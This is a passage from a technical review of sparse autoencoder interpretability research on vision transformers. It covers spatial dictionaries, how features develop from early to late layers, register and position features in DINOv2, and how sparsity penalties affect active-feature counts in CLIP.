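A product prior of this kind treats patches as independent, so an active grass feature in one patch does not make grass any more likely in the patch beside it. Real activations are not independent. Mencattini and colleagues found that in DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predict its token better than an equal number of random patches from the same image do, and that from the first layer to the last, nearby patches resemble each other more than distant ones.

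This argument shows that the loss doesn't discourage fragmentation, but not that the loss causes it. Neighbouring patches of grass usually have similar tokens, which tend to activate the same features anyway. According to Mencattini and colleagues, another cause is the limit on how many features can be active. When only a few can be, features for fragments or mixtures of concepts can reconstruct the tokens better than features for whole concepts. Some holes may also be genuine, if the encoder doesn't represent "ceiling" on every patch of the ceiling.

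### A dictionary that takes neighbours into account

Their remedy, the spatial sparse autoencoder, splits the activations on each patch into two parts, $f_i = s_i + r_i$. The smooth part $s_i$ is for content that neighbouring patches share, and the local part $r_i$ is for edges, small objects and other departures from it. The loss gains an extra term:

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{(i,j)} \big(\lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2 - \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert^2\big) + \kappa \sum_i \lVert r_i \rVert^2\Big]$$

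The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches, $\mu$ sets the strength of the whole term, and the part with $\kappa$ keeps it from falling without limit. A smooth feature that is active at strength 1 on only the first three patches in a row of six has the pattern 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with one jump between neighbours and a sum of 1. If the active patches are spread out as 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, there are five jumps and the sum is 5. Shuffling the patches now changes the loss, and scattered smooth features add more to it than compact ones. The local part has the opposite sign, so contrast between neighbours lowers the loss.

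Mencattini and colleagues first tried this on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They report that it recovered those features better in 288 of 300 settings. That count appears to be an average over four kinds of dictionary, since recovery improved in all 300 comparisons for TopK and BatchTopK, in 98.7% for JumpReLU (a variant with a learned threshold for each feature) and in 85.7% for ReLU.

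The figure overstates what the spatial penalty achieves. In the synthetic tests, the spatial model received the smooth and local parts of the data separately, while the ordinary dictionary received only their sum. Even without the penalty, a model given the separated data beat the ordinary dictionary in 98% or 99% of 159 configurations, depending on the measure. A fairer test gives the separated data to models with and without the penalty. In that test, the penalty improved the match between learned and true features in 96% of configurations at its lowest strength but only 64% at its highest.

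In real tokens, the two parts are mixed. For DINOv2, the model estimates the smooth part of a patch from up to 12 nearby patches, excluding the patch itself, and then finds local features for what remains. Mencattini and colleagues trained it on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with every region labelled by people. For each label, they found the feature whose map best fitted the labelled regions. They scored the fit with F1, which falls when a map misses patches or includes extra ones, and divided that score by the F1 of a linear classifier trained on the labels.

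With 16 active features per patch, this normalised score rose by 4 to 8 points for all four kinds of dictionary. The activations also followed the boundaries of labelled regions more closely. A language model that was not told which dictionary each map came from rated the spatial version higher on average. The normalised score also improved on a second collection of labelled scenes without further tuning.

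Most of the improvement in the maps doesn't depend on the model filling in each patch from its neighbours. In an ablation that calculates the smooth part from the patch's own token, switching on the spatial penalty still raised the normalised score by a median of 6.5 points. Using the neighbours added about 2 more.

The cost is worse reconstruction. With 16 active features, the share of variance recovered fell by between 11 and 18 points, depending on the kind of dictionary. The results for TopK show how the two measures trade off:

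| Active features per patch | Variance recovered, ordinary | Normalised F1, ordinary | Variance recovered, spatial | Normalised F1, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0 | 45.1% | 67.0 |
| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5 | 52.4% | 65.4 |
| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6 | 61.1% | 61.0 |
| 256 | 91.2% | 48.0 | 69.1% | 57.3 |

In every row, the spatial dictionary fits the labels better but reconstructs the tokens worse. Its advantage is smaller when the two dictionaries reconstruct the tokens equally well. The ordinary dictionary with 8 active features and the spatial one with 64 both recover 61.1% of the variance, and the spatial one fits the labels better by only 3 points. At around 70%, the ordinary dictionary with 16 active features and the spatial one with 256 score almost the same. Much of the gain at a fixed number of active features therefore comes with a loss of information from the tokens.

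The missing part is mostly fine detail. The ordinary dictionary's lead in variance recovered is 11 points for broad patterns across the image and 37 points for the finest patterns. Mencattini and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because concepts rarely vary at such a fine scale. That is reasonable for large regions such as ceilings and lawns, which make up much of ADE20K. But a dog's nose may fill a single patch, and their TopK settings leave only 2 of the 16 active features on each patch for local content.

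## How features change from early to late layers

Almost all the features described so far come from a single layer near the end of an encoder. To find out what the tokens contain in earlier layers, researchers train a separate dictionary at each of several layers and compare the features. They usually expect the same order as in convolutional networks, an older design for image models, where early layers detect edges and colours, middle layers detect textures and parts, and late layers detect whole objects.

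Two comparisons based on chosen examples roughly fit this order. In an appendix, *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* compares PatchSAE's dictionary for layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/16 with dictionaries for layers 2, 5 and 8. For a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the three most active features at layer 11 represented the bridge. The top features at layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape, and those at layer 2 were hard to interpret.

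In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, whose 24 layers they number from 0. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 features at layers 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22. Their examples from early layers are features for colour, simple texture and position, those from middle layers are for objects, and those from late layers are for whole scenes and events. They chose layer 18 for work on objects, so object features are still prominent three quarters of the way through the network. Neither comparison includes counts of each kind of feature, and a dictionary this large probably contains a few examples of almost anything.

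### A census of three encoders

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives hand-assigned labels for 200 features at each layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs (the "supervised model" below), all of the Base size. The 6,600 labelled features would cover 11 of the 12 layers in each model, and the paper's examples come from layers numbered 0 to 10.

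Annotators saw the photographs that activated a feature most and also the individual patches that did so. The patches are especially useful in early layers, where a feature may be active on just one patch of a photograph. PatchSAE's galleries rank whole photographs, which may be one reason why its layer-2 features looked meaningless. The annotators chose from 11 labels:

| Label | What the strongest patches or images share |
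|---|---|
| Line | A straight or curved line within the patch |
| Shape | A geometric shape, such as a circle, within the patch |
| Colour | A colour or an abrupt change of colour |
| Texture | A repeated pattern |
| Object | A concrete thing, such as the sky, a dog or a dog's nose |
| Semantic | A consistent high-level idea, even if no single word fits it |
| Background | Everything except the main object |
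| Positional | A fixed place in the image, whatever is there |
| Miscellaneous | A clear resemblance that fits no other label |
| Polysemantic | Several unrelated groups |
| Uninterpretable | Nothing recognisable |

The team charted the share of features with each label, layer by layer. Low-level features such as colours and lines are most prominent in the early layers, and objects and other high-level concepts make up a growing share in later layers. The pattern is similar in all three models, despite their different training. If the 200 features are a random sample, a share of 20% has a margin of error of five or six percentage points, so the data can show a broad trend but not small differences between neighbouring layers.

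Early features also depend more on the patch grid. One feature at layer 0 of the supervised model responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch. By layer 5, one feature responds to the foreheads of animals that look quite different from one another.

In a separate blind rating of features and neurons, early and late features were generally easier to interpret than middle ones. Some middle features represented the narrow space between two objects, or vanishing points, where parallel lines seem to meet. These are more abstract than colours but aren't parts of objects, so they have no obvious place in the expected order.

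The labels could be biased. Annotators also saw which classes went with a feature, which could make late features look more like objects. The team cross-checked its labels but doesn't mention hiding the layer from annotators in its description of the census. An annotator who expects colours early and objects late could label the same set of blue patches "colour" at layer 1 and "object" (sky) at layer 9.

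### How later features build on earlier ones

The team tested curve features on drawings, which gave better evidence than photographs. Each patch of a drawing contained a curve, and the team varied the angle and curvature and recorded the highest activation at each angle. Each curve feature in the second layer of the supervised model responded to a particular angle, and together the features covered every angle. The drawings contain only curves, so scenery and objects cannot explain the result. The test doesn't show how strongly the same features respond to straight lines.

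To trace where such features come from, the team linked the dictionaries of neighbouring layers. It estimated the importance of a link from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ as

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $m$ is the output of interest, usually the score for a class, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ across the dataset. Suppose that $u$ is 1.5 above its median, that each unit of $u$ adds 0.4 to $d$, and that each unit of $d$ adds 2 to the class score. The link's importance is then 1.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2. Starting from the last layer, the team kept the few most important features, then the features in the layer before that contributed most to those, and so on back to layer 0. The result is called a circuit.

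The team traced how the network builds a curve feature by using that feature's activation as $m$. Features for colour contrast at layer 0 feed a line feature at layer 1, which feeds a curve feature at layer 2. Lines and curves then combine in a layer-3 feature for the upper half of a curve. Earlier researchers had traced much the same sequence in the convolutional network Inception v1, and the team found similar circuits in CLIP and DINOv2. Similarly, some features for exact positions, which become rarer with depth, contribute to a layer-3 feature for the left side of an object.

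### One concept from layer to layer

When the supervised model processes a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the three most important features at each layer mainly concern the colour green from layer 0 to layer 5. Features for round shapes appear at layer 6 and become more specific, with features for round fruit by layer 8. A feature active only for Granny Smiths appears at layer 9, persists to the last layer and dominates the classification.

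Other concepts develop less regularly. In CLIP, the circuit for a wall clock starts with features for the background around the clock. Features for numbers follow at layer 6, tick marks at layer 7, round clocks at layer 8 and clocks in general at layer 9, so the last step goes from a narrower concept to a broader one. For a street sign in the supervised model, features represent stripes at layer 0, diagonal lines at layer 1, curves at layer 2, and letters and digits from layer 3. Features for wide boards and signboards appear only at layers 8 and 9. Layer 3 is surprisingly early for letters, although a feature for dense, thin strokes could look much the same in a gallery.

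The team checked the apple circuit by comparing the directions of its features. Each layer's features most closely matched the circuit's own features in the next layer, which suggests that the network carries much of the description forward rather than rebuilding it at every layer. The evidence that features combine is weaker. One layer-4 feature seems to draw on two layer-3 features. Their directions have similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 to its own, where 1 would be a perfect match, and their sum has a similarity of 0.62. But another layer-3 feature reaches 0.68 by itself, so the directions alone don't favour the combination.

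A more serious gap appears between layers 8 and 9, where the Granny Smith feature first appears. The error term, the part of the tokens that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, seems to contribute substantially there. The named features explain only part of the step from round fruit to a particular apple, which is the most important step for the claim that simple features combine into a complex one.

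In a broader test on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, switching off a circuit's features at one layer reduced the activation of its later features by about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. This shows that earlier features help cause later ones. But these figures are averages over circuits of many sizes, so they don't show that three features per layer are enough to explain an apple.

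One application also tests whether the features are named correctly. ImageNet's freight cars often have graffiti, and the circuit for "freight car" combines features for graffiti, containers and wheels at layer 9. The team switched off the graffiti feature and similarly misleading features for six other classes, such as the bird feeder feature for hummingbirds. The model's score for telling pictures of the real thing from pictures with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while its ImageNet accuracy barely changed (84.9% before, 84.8% after). If the graffiti feature had represented freight cars themselves, switching it off should have made them harder to recognise.

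### Class tokens: single classes and broad groups

The class token starts as the same vector for every image, so its early layers can't be expected to show colours and edges as patch tokens do. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained class-token dictionaries at all 40 layers of a large DINOv2. They counted how many features match a whole group in WordNet, the hierarchy of English words from which ImageNet takes its classes. For each feature, they calculated

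$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of classes that activate the feature}}{\text{number of classes in the smallest group containing them all}}$$

A feature active on three of the four classes in a group has a coverage of 0.75. If it is also active on teapots, the smallest group that contains all its classes may be as broad as "object", and coverage then falls almost to zero. A single unrelated class can therefore hide an otherwise good match between a feature and a group.

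At layer 24, most features were active either on one class or on many dissimilar ones. Features that matched groups of classes became more common towards layer 36, where 90 features each covered a whole group, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays. Those 90 are under 1% of the layer's 12,288 features, but they are unlikely to be due to chance, because across all layers 479 dictionary features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 in an equally large set of random directions.

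Dictionary features showed little activation in the early layers, and Olson and colleagues conclude that the class token contains no information there. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If the early class token varies only slightly between images, a sparsity penalty can make the training loss lower when the dictionary ignores that variation than when it represents it.

Label entropy varies less consistently with depth. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained a very small vision transformer to classify images and fitted class-token dictionaries at all 12 layers. Label entropy was high in the later layers when they used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, but high in the earlier layers when they used a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes.

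They suspect that dictionary size is responsible. Each dictionary had only 960 features, too few to give each of 1,000 classes its own, but plenty for ten. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with larger dictionaries. In any case, rising entropy can't by itself show that features are becoming more abstract, since features that mix unrelated classes also have high entropy.

### What late layers take from early ones

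A dictionary trained on one layer can't show how much its contents owe to earlier layers. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, used a model that spans all 12 layers of CLIP. A cross-layer transcoder turns the input of each MLP into sparse features, then reconstructs the output of every MLP from the features of its own layer and all earlier ones:

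$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i W^{i \to j}$$

Here $z_i$ holds the features at layer $i$, and $W^{i \to j}$ converts them into a contribution to layer $j$. The share of layer $i$ in the result is

$$C_{i \to j} = \frac{\langle z_i W^{i \to j},\, \hat{y}_j \rangle}{\lVert \hat{y}_j \rVert^2}$$

averaged over tokens and images. The shares for each target layer add up to 1, and a negative share means that a layer's contribution partly opposes the total.

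For patch tokens, most of each output came from features of the same layer. For the class token, the shares were spread over many layers, and several early layers contributed about as much to the final output as the last layer did, or more. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested the scores on the last MLP using images from 100 ImageNet classes. Removing the highest-scoring layer's contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four layers' contributions left it at 80.6%. On the small images of CIFAR-100, the two changes had nearly the same effect. Accuracy was 61.3% with all layers, 59.7% without the top layer, and 60.0% with only the top four.

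A large share for an early layer doesn't prove that the network carries that layer's features forward unchanged. The real MLP reads only the residual stream at its own layer, but the transcoder can use any earlier feature that helps predict the output. The transcoder also leaves attention out of the decomposition, which matters because the class token gathers information from patches through attention.

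Chatzoudis and colleagues took one picture of surfing and, at each layer, looked for the training pictures with the most similar class-token features. The matches had similar colours and layout at early layers, similar arrangements of people and objects at middle layers, and showed surfing at the deepest layers. This again follows the expected order, but it is only one example.

### Do simple features disappear?

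Simple features remain in the late layers but make up a smaller share. The supervised model's circuit for a tabby cat has features for stripes and fur at layer 9, alongside one for the cat's face. CLIP's circuit for an oscilloscope has a feature for a red line at layer 9, which feeds a "wire" feature at layer 10. Other late examples are PatchSAE's "yellow" feature and the border and compression features that Daujotas found in CLIP's output.

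Two broader measurements agree with these examples. In the cross-layer transcoders, the first layer accounts for a noticeable share of the patch outputs at every depth. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest this may reflect edges and textures that persist. Järve and colleagues searched every layer for features that ranked test images in a similar order. Features with matches in many layers came mainly from the earlier layers, and the matches for first-layer features spread across more layers as training went on. This is probably because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so early information stays unless a later layer cancels it. However, neither measurement shows that the features involved represent colours or textures.

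### Could the dictionaries' settings explain the differences?

Comparing layers also means comparing their dictionaries, and no choice of settings treats all layers alike. PatchSAE used the same penalty at every layer, but its dictionaries averaged 243 active features per token at layer 2, 299 at layer 5, 182 at layer 8 and 149 at layer 11. The three most active features therefore make up less of the description at layer 2 than at layer 11, which could make layer 2 look less meaningful than it is.

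| Study | Encoder | Layers | Features per layer | Evidence about content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Supervised model, DINOv2, CLIP | 11 each | Varies | 200 hand-labelled features per layer |
| *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 4 | 49,152 | Chosen examples |
| Lim and colleagues, *VisualScratchpad* | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 6 | 32,768 | Chosen examples |
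| Olson and colleagues | DINOv2, class token | 40 | 12,288 | Counts of features matching WordNet groups |
| Järve and colleagues | Small supervised model, class token | 12 | 960 | Label entropy |

The hand-labelled census used different dictionary settings at each layer. The team chose dictionaries whose squared error was below 15% of the token's squared length, and found that deeper layers, except the last two, generally needed more features or more active features to meet this limit. In the supervised model, the example features are numbered up to 1,438 in layers 0 to 5, 3,063 in layers 6 to 9 and 1,534 in layer 10, which suggests that the dictionaries for layers 6 to 9 were about twice as large as the others.

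Larger dictionaries tend to divide broad concepts into narrower ones, so part of the increase in object features could come from having more features available. For example, one feature for fruit could become separate features for apples, lemons and figs. The exact shares in the census are therefore less certain than the broad order, which the studies that kept their settings fixed also found.

The same problem affects attempts to find the most interpretable layer. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* presents publicly released dictionaries for eight layers of an openly trained CLIP ViT-L/14. Each dictionary has 65,536 features, with 32 active per token, and was trained on 1.2 billion tokens. In an automatic test of whether each feature has a single meaning, layer 20 scored highest, ahead of the more commonly used layer 22. The developers called this finding preliminary.

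The developers also reported that layer 20's features were active most often. But each token activates 32 of the 65,536 features at every layer, so the average feature must be active on about one token in 2,000 regardless of layer. Any difference between layers must come from how the activity is divided among features or how the developers counted it. For example, layers can use different numbers of features overall, even though the number active per token is fixed. If many features at one layer are never active, the rest must be active more often.

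## Which tokens a feature fires on: position, class-token and register features

Label entropy and reference images describe the pictures on which a feature is active. Researchers can also count the tokens on which it is active, which requires no labels. A feature that is active in the left-hand column of patches whatever the picture shows probably represents position. One that is active only on register tokens is unlikely to represent part of an object, because registers don't correspond to any location in the image.

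### One dictionary for 261 tokens

Fel and colleagues made a detailed count of this kind for DINOv2 Base. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 features, with an average of 8 active per token, on all 261 tokens from each of 1.4 million ImageNet images. Each image therefore has about 261 × 8 = 2,088 activations, so the average feature is active on about one token in every 15 images. Over the whole collection, that is about 91,000 activations per feature, which is plenty to show where a feature tends to be active.

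A count of register features might describe one training run rather than DINOv2. To reduce this risk, Fel and colleagues restricted the directions that the dictionary could use. They sorted real tokens into 128,000 clusters and required each direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres $c_m$:

$$d_j = \sum_m s_{jm}\, c_m, \qquad s_{jm} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_m s_{jm} = 1$$

This keeps every direction within the range of tokens that DINOv2 produces and makes repeated runs more consistent, but the counts below still come from a single dictionary.

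### Footprint entropy

A feature's footprint is its average activation at each token position. If $f_j(n,t)$ is the activation of feature $j$ on token $t$ of image $n$, then

$$\omega_j(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_j(n,t)$$

Dividing the 261 averages by their total turns them into shares $p_j(t)$ that add up to 1. Footprint entropy measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the positions:

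$$H_j = -\sum_{t=1}^{261} p_j(t)\,\ln p_j(t)$$

A feature that uses $m$ positions equally and no others has an entropy of $\ln m$. The results for a few simple cases are:

| Positions used equally | Number | Footprint entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 261 | 5.56 |
| Left half of the patches | 128 | 4.85 |
| Bottom row of patches | 16 | 2.77 |
| The four registers | 4 | 1.39 |
| The class token | 1 | 0 |

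Entropy is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a feature confined to half the image scores only slightly lower than one that fires evenly across the whole image. Entropy also doesn't show which positions a feature fires on. A feature that fires evenly on four corner patches scores 1.39, the same as one that fires evenly on the four registers. Fel and colleagues therefore also looked at average activation maps and counted the features that fire on only one type of token.

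A feature can have low entropy for reasons unrelated to position or token type. One reason is rarity, since a feature active on only four tokens in the entire collection can't score above 1.39, wherever those tokens are. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) compares how often features are active in different groups of tokens and finds that most are rarely active in any of them. Another reason is that people usually photograph their subject near the middle of the frame, so a feature for dogs' noses will have activations somewhat concentrated there, even if it would respond equally well to a nose in the corner.

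### One class-token feature and hundreds of register features

Most of the 32,000 features have high footprint entropy, so they are not tied to particular tokens. Fel and colleagues found that some low-entropy features are active only in one region of the image, such as the left side or the bottom. Another is active only on the class token, and hundreds are active only on registers.

The class-token feature is active for every image, so it carries no information about what an image shows. It is closely related to the class token's position vector, and Fel and colleagues compare it to an ID or a passport. Training the dictionary can produce such a feature because class tokens have something in common that other tokens lack, and one feature that is always active on them can reconstruct it.

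There are hundreds of register features, although the same reasoning would account for only about four, one for each register. Each feature's reference images share a property of the whole picture, such as lighting style, motion blur or rippling light patterns from water. The shared property can also be an artistic style or a lens effect, such as wide-angle distortion or a shallow depth of field. None of the features seems to represent an object or a part of one.

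If each of the 32,000 features fired on only one token position, and the features were divided evenly among positions, each position would have about 123 exclusive features. The four registers would have about 490 in total, so "hundreds" is roughly what an even split would give. The class token is the exception, with one exclusive feature instead of 123.

The class token may still contain a lot, since a feature for dogs that is active on both the class token and the patches showing a dog would not count as exclusive to either. Patches could easily share features like those for whales and warships that Olson and colleagues found in the class token of a larger DINOv2. Registers seem to differ from the class token mainly in how much of their content the patches don't share.

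The names of the register features have weaker support than the count. They come from looking at reference images, and Fel and colleagues don't say how many of the hundreds fit the description. Reference images for motion blur may share a subject, such as sport or traffic, and a register feature has no map to help separate the two. A better test would be to add blur to a sharp photograph and check whether the feature fires.

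Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, examine registers without a dictionary. Their decoder turns the patch and register tokens back into an image. They substitute the registers while leaving the decoder unchanged to see which properties of the image depend on the registers. A footprint can't show this, because a property present in the registers might also be recoverable from the patches.

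### Left, right and bottom

Fel and colleagues also plotted how often each feature is active against its average strength when active. The more often a feature is active, the weaker it tends to be. Three outliers are active across the entire dataset, at fairly low strength. They indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

If each of these three features were active on half of the patches, together they would account for 384 of the 2,088 activations in an average image, or 18%, without representing anything in the picture.

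"Left" and "right" are more convincing position features than "bottom". Photographs tend to have ground at the bottom and sky at the top, so a feature for grass, floors and tarmac could look like a feature for the bottom of the image. The left and right sides don't differ in this way, since most scenes are about as likely to occur as their mirror images.

### Reading position from the tokens

To measure how much information about position the tokens carry, Fel and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict which of the 261 positions a single token $x$ came from. The classifier learns a vector $w_i$ for each position $i$ and picks the position with the largest value of $w_i \cdot x$ plus a constant. Random guessing would be right about 0.4% of the time.

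The classifier is almost always right in the early layers. It can recover exact patch positions up to about layer 8, after which its accuracy drops sharply. The class token and registers remain easy to identify through the last layer.

The classifier has 256 vectors for the patches, and their rank measures how many independent directions they span. In early layers the rank is high, so the positions are spread over many directions and are easy to tell apart. The rank falls steadily with depth until the vectors lie close to a two-dimensional plane. By then a patch's position amounts to two coordinates, one horizontal and one vertical.

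This compression helps explain the drop in accuracy. With 256 positions on one small plane, neighbours are close together, so other differences between tokens can easily hide the gap between row 7 and row 8. The far left and far right are still easy to tell apart. Fel and colleagues compare the change to two kinds of coding in animal brains, one in which each cell stands for a particular place and another in which each dimension represents a continuous value such as horizontal position.

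The three position features are also consistent with the plane. Activations can't be negative, so a dictionary needs at least three directions to reach every point of a plane from its centre. "Left", "right" and "bottom" could do this if the first two also point slightly towards the top, though Fel and colleagues don't report whether they do.

As a check, they calculated the average token at each position over a million images and found a similar fall in rank. But averaging doesn't fully separate position from content. Many photographs have sky at the top, so the average top-row token still carries some information about sky, and a classifier can use the same cue. Some of the vertical dimension may therefore reflect the usual layout of photographs. Comparing the same picture upright and upside down would help separate position from content.

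Position is also not the main difference between the patches of one image. Fel and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the patches of individual images. Position was related mainly to the third to fifth components. They also plotted the top three components as colours, which for DINOv2 gave smooth maps that follow the outlines of objects. In an example with a rabbit, the map stayed smooth after they removed the position directions from every token, so position does not explain the smoothness there.

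### Position features in earlier layers

DINOv2 loses exact positions late in the network, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* finds a similar pattern in a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs. Position features in its early layers respond to particular rows, columns or patches, while those in deeper layers cover broader areas with less definite edges. Together, the position features cover the whole grid.

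The team found these features automatically by measuring the mutual information between a feature's activity and a patch's position. If $r_p$ is the share of images in which the feature is active at position $p$, and $r$ is its average over all $T$ positions, then

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[r_p \ln\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\ln\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right]$$

A feature that is equally active everywhere scores zero. In a 14 by 14 grid of patches, a feature that is always active in the left-hand column and never elsewhere has $r = 1/14$ and scores 0.26. The team counted any feature scoring above 0.05 as a position feature. They report that other reasonable thresholds gave similar results because position features were clearly separated from the rest.

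Unlike footprint entropy, mutual information depends on how often a feature is active. A feature that is active only in the left-hand column, and in just one image out of a thousand, still has a low footprint entropy of ln 14, or 2.64. But its mutual information is only about 0.0002, which is below the threshold. Even a feature that is always active on one patch and never on any other would fall below it, with a score of 0.03. The features that the team describes as responding to particular patches are therefore probably also active on a neighbouring patch or two.

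This makes the test good at finding features for position alone but bad at finding ones that combine position with content, such as the layer-3 feature for the left side of an object. In that feature's circuit, two sharp position features at layer 0 contribute to a broader one at layer 1. Part of the input at layer 2 comes from the error term, so the named features account for only some of the path.

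### What this means for the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis describes each token as a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions from a long list. Features that are always active fit awkwardly with this description but don't formally contradict it, because the hypothesis limits the number of features per token. A "left" feature can be one of a token's eight without violating that limit.

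A more direct problem is that some features point in almost exactly opposite directions. The pairs Fel and colleagues found include one for vertical and horizontal lines and another for white and black shirts. The inner product of each pair is close to −1, whereas it would be close to 0 if the directions were nearly perpendicular. When Fel and colleagues computed 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions that were as close to perpendicular as they could make them, no two had an inner product larger than 0.066 in absolute value.

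The dictionary's design may cause some of these pairs. Its activations can't be negative, so it needs two features to describe a quantity that varies in both directions. If activations could be negative, one direction could represent both white and black shirts, and the conflict with the hypothesis would disappear.

The rest of the dictionary is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Even excluding the opposite pairs, more of its directions resemble one another than in a random set. This could be partly because each direction is required to be an average of real tokens, and such averages keep whatever the tokens have in common. Fel and colleagues interpret the similarity as structure in DINOv2 itself, but training a dictionary without that requirement would help test their interpretation.

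### Active features on CLIP's class and patch tokens

The original CLIP has no registers, so the main comparison is between its class token and its patches. In their paper on steering CLIP, Joseph and colleagues found that the patch tokens of ViT-B/32 had 300 to 700 active features, with more near the centre of the image in every layer. They suggest that the central patches contain more information, which makes sense for photographs with the subject in the middle.

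By contrast, few features were active on the class token in the early layers, and many more were active from around layers 6 and 7. *Prisma*, by Joseph and colleagues, gives more detailed figures for the same encoder. The second and third columns below describe dictionaries trained on all tokens with the same sparsity penalty. The last column gives the share of features that are ever active in dictionaries trained only on class tokens, with TopK keeping 64 features active.

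| Layer (from 0) | Active features, average over all tokens | Active features on the class token | Features ever active, class-only dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,111 | 40 | 46.8% |
| 1 | 1,508 | 27 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 2,054 | 78 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 1,954 | 229 | 21.9% |
| 6 | 1,718 | 321 | 28.8% |
| 7 | 1,688 | 494 | 65.8% |
| 8 | 1,571 | 791 | 93.8% |
| 9 | 1,534 | 1,053 | 98.9% |
| 11 | 1,405 | 1,189 | 98.0% |

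The number of different features active on class tokens rises gradually across the layers, but the last column jumps from 29% to 66% between layers 6 and 7. Every class token in these dictionaries has 64 active features, so the number of different features rises because different images activate different ones. In layers 1 to 4, class tokens are apparently so similar that a few thousand features are enough for all of them. Layer 0 doesn't fit the pattern, and Joseph and colleagues don't explain why.

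They also suggest that information moves from the patches to the class token in later layers. In dictionaries trained only on patches, the share of features that ever activate is 100% at layer 7, 85% at layer 9, 100% at layer 10 and 56% at layer 11. This is weak evidence that the patches lose information, because the share doesn't fall steadily and the sparsity penalty also differs between layers.

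### Why L0 is not a property of the encoder

The figures of 300 to 700 and of well over 1,000 active features describe the same encoder, but the dictionaries in the table used a light sparsity penalty. The steering paper by Joseph and colleagues includes a direct comparison, in which they trained four dictionaries on the output of the MLP at layer 5 and changed only the penalty:

| Penalty | Active features, average over all tokens | Active features on the class token | Variance recovered |
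|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 368 | 31 | 76.8% |
| 0.00008 | 507 | 40 | 81.0% |
| 0.00005 | 930 | 93 | 88.2% |
| 0.00001 | 1,841 | 1,285 | 98.3% |

Reducing the penalty to a tenth multiplies the average L0 by five. With the strongest penalty, the average token has 12 times as many active features as the class token, but with the weakest it has only 1.4 times as many. Whether patches need far more features than the class token therefore depends on the penalty.

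In *Prisma*, Joseph and colleagues report an L0 for patches of 855 at layer 9, 89 at layer 10 and 829 at layer 11. The low value at layer 10 does not show that the layer has an unusually simple representation, because its dictionary was trained with a sparsity penalty over 1,000 times as strong as layer 9's and over 300 times as strong as layer 11's. That dictionary also recovered only 72% of the variance instead of 99%.

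A TopK dictionary avoids this problem, but the experimenter sets its L0 in advance, so we learn nothing about CLIP from an L0 of 64 at every layer. Differences between layers appear in other measurements, such as the variance recovered or the share of features ever active. BatchTopK fixes only the average L0, so comparing L0 between patches and registers could still be informative.

A higher L0 does not always mean that a dictionary captures more. For class tokens at layer 11, a dictionary with an L1 penalty had an L0 of 386 and recovered 65% of the variance, while a TopK dictionary of the same size had an L0 of 64 and recovered 84%. L0 alone also doesn't show the sparse-to-rich change in the class-only dictionaries with an L1 penalty, since it falls from 935 at layer 0 to 386 at layer 11. The share of their features that are ever active rises from 4% to nearly 100%, so the evidence for a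 change in the class token comes from several measurements that are more consistent than L0.

The change may also be specific to CLIP. Joseph and colleagues also trained dictionaries on DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and found 347 features active on the class token at layer 0 and 959 at layer 1. They don't list the penalties for DINO, so these numbers can't be compared directly with CLIP's, but there is no sign that DINO's class token stays sparse until the middle of the network.

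### What each kind of dictionary reveals and misses

A dictionary trained only on class tokens is well suited to studying what CLIP's output depends on, because CLIP computes its output from the class token. But it doesn't show where in the image a feature appears, and in the early layers the class token contains little for it to describe.

Patch dictionaries show where in an image a feature fires, and they include position features that we wouldn't expect from a dictionary trained only on class tokens. However, the encoder may not use the features they find. CLIP doesn't use its patch tokens after the last layer. Joseph and colleagues found that replacing them with reconstructions at that point left the loss unchanged, but any replacement would have done the same. A clear feature in those tokens is therefore evidence of what they contain, but not of what CLIP passes on. DINOv2 is different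 because programs for classification, segmentation and depth often use its patch tokens directly.

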